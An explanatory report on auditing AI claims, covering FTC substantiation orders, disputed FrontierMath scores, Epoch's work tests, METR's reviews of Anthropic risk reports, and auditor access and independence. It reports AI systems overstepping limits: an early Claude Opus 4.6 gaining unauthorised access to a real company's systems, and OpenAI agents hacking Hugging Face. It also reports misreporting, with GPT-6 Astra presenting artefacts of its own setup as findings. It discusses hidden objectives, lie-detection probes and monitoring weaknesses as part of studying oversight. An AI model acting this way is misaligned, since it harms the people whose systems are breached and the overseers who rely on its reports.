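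IntelliVision must have competent testing before it makes any claim about accuracy or lack of bias. The FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) explains that the company must record how many images and how many different people each test used, along with any information it collected about those people's demographics and skin tone. These records would show whether a company had counted altered copies as new faces.

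Neither order requires an outside audit. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC declined, replying that requiring the company to have and keep evidence was enough. Workado can evaluate its own product, as the vendors did in Ontario, but the FTC can require it to produce the records within ten days and have FTC staff pose as customers.

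The penalties so far are mild. Workado had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must file compliance reports, but the order does not require it to pay anything. Each violation of the order could cost the company up to $53,088.

A settlement does not establish that the allegations are true. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the charges. The findings in Workado's order cover only the company's identity and the FTC's authority over it. Outsiders can check some of the evidence because the students and NIST published their results. But they must rely on the FTC for the claims that Workado used the students' model and that neither company had adequate tests of its own. Outside auditors would have struggled to establish either claim without the power to demand documents.

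### Enforcement since 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC, which Ferguson now chaired, approved the final Workado order the following month by three votes to none.

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant could generate customer reviews. Inside Privacy describes this as the agency's first action under the plan. The complaint had argued that Rytr gave users the means to deceive people with fake reviews. The commissioners replied in the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the tool had legitimate uses and that nobody had alleged that users had published any false reviews. The case concerned what customers might do with the product, not an accuracy claim. The commissioners added that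 they would still act against companies that deceive people about what their AI can do.

In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms to pay a total of $930,000 over a service called "Active Listening". The firms had advertised that AI could pick up conversations through consumers' smart devices and use them to target advertisements. Lustigman and Greenbaum report that, according to the FTC, the service did not listen to anyone.

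The FTC has also begun to use the word "accuracy" in another sense. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with state laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), who work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. They urge the agency to withdraw the proposal and concentrate on protecting consumers. To decide that a law has made an AI system's answers less accurate, the FTC may need its own view of what the right answers are, whereas in the Workado case it only had to compare the company's claim with its evidence.

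### The burden on small firms

A proper test costs a start-up about as much as it costs a large company, but the start-up has fewer sales to pay for it. Small firms also often build on other companies' models and may know little about how those models were trained. It is also unclear how much testing is enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing. A cautious firm might therefore keep quiet about a product that is better, and buyers would lose useful information. Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* similarly argues that advertisements about the health benefits of breakfast cereals taught the public a great deal and would have done little harm if wrong.

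In his dissent from the original Rytr order, Ferguson warned that such cases could "turn honest innovators into lawbreakers". That objection applies more strongly to Rytr's order, which banned a product feature, than to Workado's, which lets the company sell its detector and make any claim it can support. Under the substantiation rule, the FTC also weighs the cost of obtaining evidence. False claims also hurt honest small firms, because a company that tests its detector and truthfully advertises 85% accuracy will lose customers to one that makes up a figure of 98%.

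Workado could have afforded to test its detector on 500 blog posts and articles from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and another 500 written by the four AI systems. If the detector had been 98% accurate on such text, the result would have had a margin of error of about one percentage point. Testing for bias costs more because the vendor needs several hundred texts or faces from each group. A vendor that cannot afford this can still sell its product without claiming that it is free of bias.

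## Frontier AI developers' claims reviewed by outside evaluators

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. This test is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. OpenAI said that o3 had used an "aggressive" amount of computing power and that no earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems. Customers could not get the announced score from the o3 model that OpenAI later sold them.

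### OpenAI's score on FrontierMath

Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. A computer can check the answers, so nobody disputed which answers were correct. But OpenAI and Epoch had probably run different models, with different amounts of computing power, on different sets of questions.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark and had tested o3 in December, said that the released model differed from the one it had tested and that every version on sale used less computing power. An OpenAI employee explained the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

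Extra computing can raise a score even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model gets a problem right on three tries in ten. A single run will probably fail. If the developer runs the model on the problem 100 times and submits the most frequent answer, that answer will usually be right, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Few customers would pay for 100 runs of every question.

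The change in questions matters less. OpenAI used a version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, and Epoch used a later one with 290. A score of 25% on the first set is 45 correct answers. If Epoch kept all the old problems, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the 110 new ones would still score 15.5%. So the new questions can't explain the whole gap unless Epoch also dropped many old ones. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rest is due to the model and how much to computing power, because OpenAI never released the December version of the model.

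Epoch's result does not show that OpenAI's claim was false, because OpenAI had mentioned the aggressive setting and, as TechCrunch pointed out, its December results included a lower figure close to Epoch's. But a customer who expected 25% from o3 would have been disappointed. OpenAI had publicised the results of a version that never went on sale, whereas Amazon and Cognitec complained that auditors had tested a version older than the one on sale.

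OpenAI also paid for the benchmark. Epoch disclosed this only on the day OpenAI announced o3, saying its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch was keeping some back for its own checks. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. There is no evidence that it did, and a model that had memorised the answers would have scored far more than 10%. Still, people reading the score in December had little chance of knowing that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the answers.

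FrontierMath has since become too easy to separate the best models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like an overall accuracy rate, the index can hide uneven performance. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

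Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade. To get closer to real jobs, Epoch gave models some of its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the items on the grading sheets on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

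In one failure that would have been easy to overlook, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

Epoch tested the successors in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models roughly tied at the top of the index, but that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

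No model passed any task partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Excluding tasks that models can do means the test will keep showing failures. The removal does not explain the 17-point gap, since both models faced the same tasks. But the gap was measured on one small research organisation's work, which its own staff graded, and a law firm or a hospital could rank the models differently.

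### Anthropic's claim of low risk

A buyer can check a benchmark score by rerunning the benchmark, at least on the released model, but nobody can do the same for Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company's second general risk report, published in August 2026 and covering February to July, has a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

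Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on a chain of smaller claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm. It considers severe, unnoticed misalignment across all of a model's behaviour very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of the training it actually used, and tests of the finished models. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger.

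METR reviewed this section of the risk report as a contracted audit for Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report's internal version, which contained examples missing from the public one, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR had used more evidence in the spring, including METR's own measurements of the model, when it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

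The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

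It may seem odd to accept a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it. The following invented numbers show how this can happen. Each column multiplies three probabilities to get a fourth:

| | Developer | Reviewer | Reviewer, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has dangerous aims | 2% | 30% | 30% |
| If so, it is capable of a catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| If so, the safeguards fail | 10% | 70% | 70% |
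| Catastrophe | 0.02% | 0.02% | 2.1% |

The developer and the reviewer agree that the chance of a catastrophe is about one in 5,000. But the reviewer's estimate depends almost entirely on the model's limited abilities, and it rises a hundredfold for a stronger model. The developer's estimate would hardly change, because it rests on good aims and safeguards. METR's agreement in October therefore applies to the models Anthropic had in July and gives little reassurance about their successors.

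After reading the withheld examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had not censored the review, but it had left the examples out of its own public report, so even a careful outsider who read only that report would have formed too favourable an impression. METR could tell readers that the missing examples weakened the case for the safeguards, but readers could not judge for themselves by how much.

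Anthropic commented on a draft of the October review, and the reviewers made minor wording changes and clarified some points. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before announcing this arrangement, so the review's terms predate it.

### How much a clean record is worth

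METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about misalignment in each review, with reservations. The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted the same rating for Claude Opus 4.6 but found several supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

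An incident had in fact occurred, though not in public use. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's test partner had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic did not find out until August. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases in July and found three, but the search had missed the set containing this fourth case. Anthropic came across that set only because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR.

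Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The January incident does not contradict METR's verdict in March, since the model had caused no catastrophe and had been told, and may have believed, that its targets were not real. But METR had counted the absence of known incidents in the model's favour before Anthropic had looked for them thoroughly. The episode also suggests that an outside review can be useful before the reviewers read anything, because the developer has to put its records in order.

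### Verdicts based on confidential evidence

In November METR published two further assessments of the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. Both were based on much greater access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

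According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report was how they described AI's effect on the pace of its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

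A reader would take "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public statement to mean that Anthropic was confident the figure was below 2. Anthropic expressed no such confidence in the private text, but only someone who could compare the two versions would have noticed. The public statement may well be true, and Anthropic had some grounds for its wording because it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

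Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but a sceptical reader would need the same information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had occurred, and it listed the kinds of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

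Readers of these verdicts must therefore rely on METR's judgement and independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

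The October review, published a month after the essay, is evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic harshly in public. The objection about power is harder to answer. METR could report that Anthropic had withheld evidence but could not make the company release it, whereas the FTC can compel a vendor to hand over its test records.

### What the rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties. When they release a new model, they must also state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk. The act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, so a developer could comply by stating that none took part. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation,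 but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer whose evidence later proves inadequate may therefore have a better defence in California than an advertiser has before the FTC.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models but lets them do it themselves. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable.

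On September 29, 2026, the White House reached an agreement with leading AI companies that calls on them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings and the response. But the agreement does not define who may carry out the assessment or what counts as independent (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*), so companies could meet its terms with assessments of very different quality.

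### Who is qualified to assess a frontier model

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and independent checks on the quality of their work. A firm that helped design a developer's safety controls, for example, should not judge them. She also favours accreditation where appropriate. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so an accreditation requirement would bring it business and could shut out competitors, possibly including research groups like METR. Her argument about conflicts of interest is still sound, and she accepts that assessments need people who understand how models behave as well as trained auditors.

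An assurance firm assessing Anthropic's monitoring system might check that it was running every day, that someone reviewed its alerts, and that the company kept records. METR's researchers would examine whether the system could recognise a dangerous action at all, which it could fail to do even if it passed all of the firm's checks.

Others doubt that an evaluator can stay independent while working inside a developer's offices, as Amodei proposed. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, who called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that auditors who go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Talking to staff more makes such friendships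 more likely, yet Chiodo also said that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because someone who receives a million documents can do no more with them than someone who receives none.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but reserved the right to remove proprietary and security-sensitive material. Chiodo and Edwards both thought this left the company too much control. They too have a professional interest in the outcome, since Chiodo does audits and Edwards directs a consultancy, though Desai's firm stands to gain more directly from an accreditation rule.

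Chiodo would also require an audit team to match the development team role for role, on the grounds that people cannot audit work they do not understand. A strict expertise rule like this would exclude most accountants, and few organisations outside the developers could assemble such a team. Many of the people qualified to join one have worked for a developer or have friends who do, so a strict independence rule would exclude some of them.

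## How the auditors got access and what limited access costs them

METR read confidential evidence, but Anthropic could decide how much of it METR published. Buolamwini and Gebru saw only the results that any customer of the face analysis products could get, and no vendor could stop them from publishing. Access and control over publication varied just as much in the other cases. Where several people audited the same kind of product, the table describes the audit named in brackets.

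| Case | Route of access | Who granted it | What the auditors could not examine | Who paid | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Public API | Nobody; any developer could sign up | Code and training data | No client | The researchers |
| Gunshot detection (city auditors) | Police records | The police | The cause of most alerts | The public | The city auditors |
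| Sepsis alert (Michigan) | Hospital records | The hospital, a customer | Epic's development data | No client | The researchers |
| Police face search | Software run in a laboratory | The Home Office, the customer | Real police searches | The Home Office | The Home Office |
| Ontario's AI scribes | Purchasing files | Supply Ontario, the buyer | The products in operation | The public | The auditor general |
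| Hiring tools (New York) | Selection records | Employers and vendors | Often the model, and many applicants' race or sex | Employers or vendors | The employers |
| FTC cases | Demands for documents | US law | Little that the vendor held | The public | The FTC |
| Frontier AI (METR) | Confidential reports and data | The developer | Whatever the developer kept back | No fee, by METR's policy | METR, subject to redactions |

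An auditor with access to a public API can choose the test cases and see what customers get, but can't see why the product fails. Records show how a system performs at the real base rate, but only for events that happened and only if someone recorded what actually happened. Purchasing files show how the buyer checked a claim, and the vendor's own documents show how the vendor arrived at it, but neither measures accuracy. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that even internal teams don't see everything, because outside researchers and users observe behaviour that may never appear in a controlled test.

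Vendors and customers that gave auditors access usually kept some control over the results, though pymetrics gave up most of that control by contract. The FTC and the government auditors were in the strongest position because they had access to documents or records and could publish what they found.

Auditors without permission can sometimes design tests that work without the data they can't see. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, registered as ordinary advertisers on Facebook and LinkedIn. They ran pairs of advertisements for jobs that need much the same qualifications, such as delivery driver at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where most are women. A difference in who saw the two advertisements therefore could not be due to qualifications. The researchers found such a difference by gender on Facebook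 but not on LinkedIn. The test was harder to run on LinkedIn because its reports to advertisers, unlike Facebook's, did not include a breakdown by gender.

### Audits with thinned, anonymised or artificial data

Auditors who cannot query a system depend on the data others give them. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits to measure how much the quality of that data matters. They built one model to predict which people on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, and another to predict which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They set aside 30% of the records for the simulated auditor to estimate how differently each model treated two racial groups. They used the complete data to calculate a range for the true gap, then degraded the data and counted how often the new estimates still fell within that range.

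They compared three kinds of access. In the first, the auditor got only totals, such as how many people in each group the model had wrongly flagged. In the second, the auditor got individual records and the model's predictions. In the third, the auditor got the records without the predictions and had to train a copy of the model from a description of its type and settings. For the two kinds of access that include individual records, the share of estimates within the range was as follows, averaged over both models, each in a version with a small racial gap and a version with a large one:

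| Change to the data | With the model's predictions | With a rebuilt copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of records removed | 68% | 68% |
| Least important input removed | 54% | 25% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
| 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 32% | 25% |
| Synthetic records | under 5% | under 5% |

An auditor can still reach the right verdict when an estimate falls outside the range. Zaccour and colleagues found that auditors with a reasonably large and complete set of records would rarely misread the result. Small samples were riskier. When the recidivism model put Black people at a seven-percentage-point disadvantage, more than 10% of the results from samples of 1,000 showed a disadvantage for white people instead. Sampling error alone would reverse the sign in only about 1% of such samples. The study added variation by resampling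 each sample and repeating the audit on 100 different splits of the data, so a single careful audit would probably get the direction wrong less than 10% of the time.

Removing inputs made no difference if the vendor supplied predictions made from the full data. If the auditor had to run the model on the incomplete records, losing an important input shrank a large racial gap towards zero, and an auditor who did not know the full list of inputs would have had no warning.

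Synthetic data distorted the audit results the most. To avoid sharing real people's records, a program learns the statistical patterns in them and generates artificial records that resemble them. The synthetic records understated racial gaps found in the real ones. One of the four generators, PrivBayes, made the models look fair whether the real gap was small or large. Consultancies already recommend synthetic data for audits, and a vendor could supply it in good faith and still pass an audit it should have failed.

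Anonymised totals worked much better. The researchers used differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to each count so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. A number called ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more. With the kind of noise they used,

average error in a count = 1/ε

At an ε of 0.05, a count is off by 20 people on average, and at 0.5 it is off by two. Audits of more than 5,000 people stayed reliable at 0.05, since an error of 20 hardly matters at that size. With 1,000 people, the auditor needed an ε of about 0.5.

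Totals can be enough to support a legal case. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only totals to compare how a fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits had treated men and women, and the analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination. But an auditor with only totals cannot examine a subgroup that the vendor did not count separately, or find out why the model treats people differently.

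Real audits may go worse than these simulations. The simulated auditors always knew each person's race and the right answer, which the auditors of gunshot alerts did not. They also faced one defect at a time. The study covered only yes-or-no predictions and two groups, and the researchers created the large racial gaps by reassigning people's race in the data.

### Model access, queries and computing power

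Disputes about access usually concern how much of the model an auditor may see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a neural network trained on examples with known answers to carry out one audit task. They trained probes of different sizes on different numbers of queries. Some probes received only the model's final answer, while others also received the raw score behind it or the values computed in the model's inner layers. If two combinations of access, queries and computing power give equally good results, the auditor can substitute one resource for another.

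| Audit task | Models audited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, deeper access by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect answers that really belong to another input | 1,500 small classifiers | AUC of 0.50 from the answers alone, about 0.69 on average with every layer |
| Detect lies | Four language models | AUC of 0.90 without inner layers, 0.98 with one |

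The fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees the outputs already has the relevant information and mainly needs more of it. The range of queries was small, from four to 100 per estimate. A larger probe also reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10.

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's answer to a different input, chosen to reverse the result without looking odd. A "yes" or "no" doesn't reveal which input produced it, so the probe did no better than chance, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. The model's inner layers do contain information about the input, especially the layer closest to it. But the simulated developer handed over the genuine inner values for the substituted input. A real developer might fake those values too, though faking many layers consistently is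 harder than changing one answer. The probe also judged each answer separately, so the experiment did not test an auditor who looks for contradictions between answers.

Access to a single inner layer improved lie detection more than a large amount of extra data did. A probe with one layer and 100 examples had an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than a probe with 3,000 examples and no inner layers. Further layers added almost nothing on average. However, the researchers had trained the probes on lies that the models were instructed to tell. On other kinds of lies, the average AUC of the best-equipped probes fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more data often made the results worse. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of the instruction rather than lies in general.

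These results cover only three tasks, and the exact numbers will not transfer to a commercial product. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs and learned from randomly generated data. The language models were real, with up to 72 billion parameters, but their lies came from an existing research dataset. Goyal and colleagues also did not vary access to training data or internal documents, which were decisive in the FTC's cases. The study does show that asking how much access an auditor has is too narrow, because a vendor that refuses to open its model could still offer a fairness auditor more queries.

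### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, and the second and third tasks support their view. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would most alter the output, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out whether it has harmful abilities it does not normally show. Casper and colleagues add that a black-box auditor cannot test a model separately from the filters around it, so a dangerous model behind a good filter may look as safe as a harmless one until someone gets past the filter.

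Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. A team with the model's parameters and training data found it, and a team that could only query the model did not. The exercise does not show whether the parameters, the training data, or both mattered. Another study they cite found that lie detectors with inside access did only slightly better than those without it.

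Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum an auditor needs, and they make a good case against relying on documents and training data alone. The same data and training method can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor has to test the finished model. They compare black-box testing to crashing a car, and white-box testing to crashing it and inspecting every part. They accept that documents can expose problems testing would miss. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had read the formula could have questioned it years earlier.

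A later experiment by Cen, Goyal and Ho undermines Cen and Alur's claim that black-box tests show the system's own behaviour, at least when the developer knows it is answering an auditor. Buolamwini and Gebru were partly protected from substituted answers because they looked like any other customers. The FTC kept the same protection by reserving the right to have its staff pose as Workado's customers. An auditor who negotiates for deeper access gives up this anonymity.

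### Why vendors refuse

Vendors say that access would expose trade secrets, reveal personal data or help others copy the model. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary queries can let someone extract training text or train a cheaper imitation. But vendors already accept that risk with paying customers, so it is a poor reason to deny auditors the same access. The risk is greater if vendors hand over the parameters, since they cannot take back a leaked copy. Some companies have also disputed the need for access. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

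Governments also refuse auditors access. Zaccour and colleagues report that the Dutch government would not allow a technical audit of SyRI, its welfare fraud detection system. The British government stopped using a biased visa algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge but never released further information about it. Auditors of other public systems got their data through public records requests or court orders.

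The leading AI developers have promised more openness than they would put in a contract, according to Reuters' 2026 report *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had then sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. The proposals included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Having employees watch would protect secrets, but staff may speak less freely to an evaluator with a colleague in the room. Another source pointed out that the information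 a company most wants to protect is often what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

OpenAI's terms for METR in the summer of 2026 are an example of what a developer will accept. After OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI let three researchers work in its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the conditions. OpenAI defined the period to be examined, and the researchers were to answer seven agreed questions. They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Goyal and colleagues add that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

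OpenAI improved the terms of access during the work. It had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says so. METR could therefore tell readers where something important was missing, which is more than a New York job seeker can learn from an employer that has posted no audit.

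### Secure access and legal rights

Casper and colleagues propose several ways to give auditors deep access without leaking the model. An auditor could run any test through an interface that prevents copying of the model's parameters, or work in a secure room on the vendor's equipment under a confidentiality agreement like those common in other industries. A trusted third party, such as a regulator, could hold the data. British digital regulators have suggested a "sandbox" of this kind, where outsiders could analyse algorithms that owners had deposited. These arrangements address copying and privacy, but not who decides what the auditor may publish.

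Auditors in other industries have gained access despite trade secrets. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits of AI systems made of several connected parts. It cites a shared international programme for medical devices that gives authorities full access to what they audit. Nearly 75% of the audits in the review took an internal approach.

Outsiders also risk retaliation. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, abandoned a study of Instagram's algorithms under pressure from Meta, which owns Instagram. Zaccour and colleagues call for legal protection for outside auditors. Such a law could shield researchers who test a product in good faith and handle personal data responsibly, but it would not give them more access than they already have.

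The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by creating a right of access. The largest online platforms and search engines must undergo an independent audit every year and give data to researchers whom the authorities have vetted. A platform must justify any refusal, and commercial interest alone is not enough. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Platforms must anonymise personal data or replace names with codes unless this would make the research impossible. The exception is important because altered data can mislead badly. In 2025 Zaccour and colleagues found that the rules still lacked practical guidance on reconciling audits with data protection law. The act also does not apply to most kinds of software in the eight cases, such as a hospital's sepsis alert or an employer's screening tool, because they are not online platforms.

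### Independence when the vendor controls access

Money is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit firm should not depend on any single client for a material share of its revenue, and should keep audits strictly separate from consulting. Birhane and colleagues found that consultancies that audit for clients publish little about their methods, and that one law firm markets its AI audits as "privileged and confidential". They also found that many of the prominent academic audits they surveyed had co-authors at large technology companies, who were usually examining their own employers' systems or data.

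The organisations that evaluate frontier AI have tried to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. It also asks companies to bring in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the forum's 12 members share staff and donors with one another and with the AI industry.

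Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticises the forum's detailed standard because its employment check does not cover people who recently left an AI company or have a job offer from one. The paper also objects that the standard cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. Shared staff and donors do not prove that any finding was wrong, but METR's account supports the point about future invitations. METR wrote in its OpenAI report that it relies on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

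Refusing payment does not remove this pressure, because the developer still decides who gets access next time. A law that guaranteed access, or a regulator that assigned the evaluators, would reduce it, but for now developers choose their evaluators. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four credible but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

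## What it takes to show that a claim is false or unsupported

An auditor who has access still has to show that the results contradict the vendor's claim. This is hardest when the vendor and its customers understand a word in the claim differently.

### What counts as a hallucination

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate the American market for legal research, began selling AI tools that answer lawyers' questions in 2023 and 2024. A language model used alone often produces made-up court cases, an error known as hallucination. The companies' tools first search a legal database and pass the results to the model. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

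*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these tools with 202 legal questions. Eighty were general research questions, such as those in bar exams, and 70 concerned law that had changed or that differed between courts. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, registered the questions publicly before the test, so nobody could accuse them of picking the ones the tools got wrong. They pasted in each question and graded each answer by hand. In a sample of 48 answers, another grader who had not seen the first grades agreed with 85% of them.

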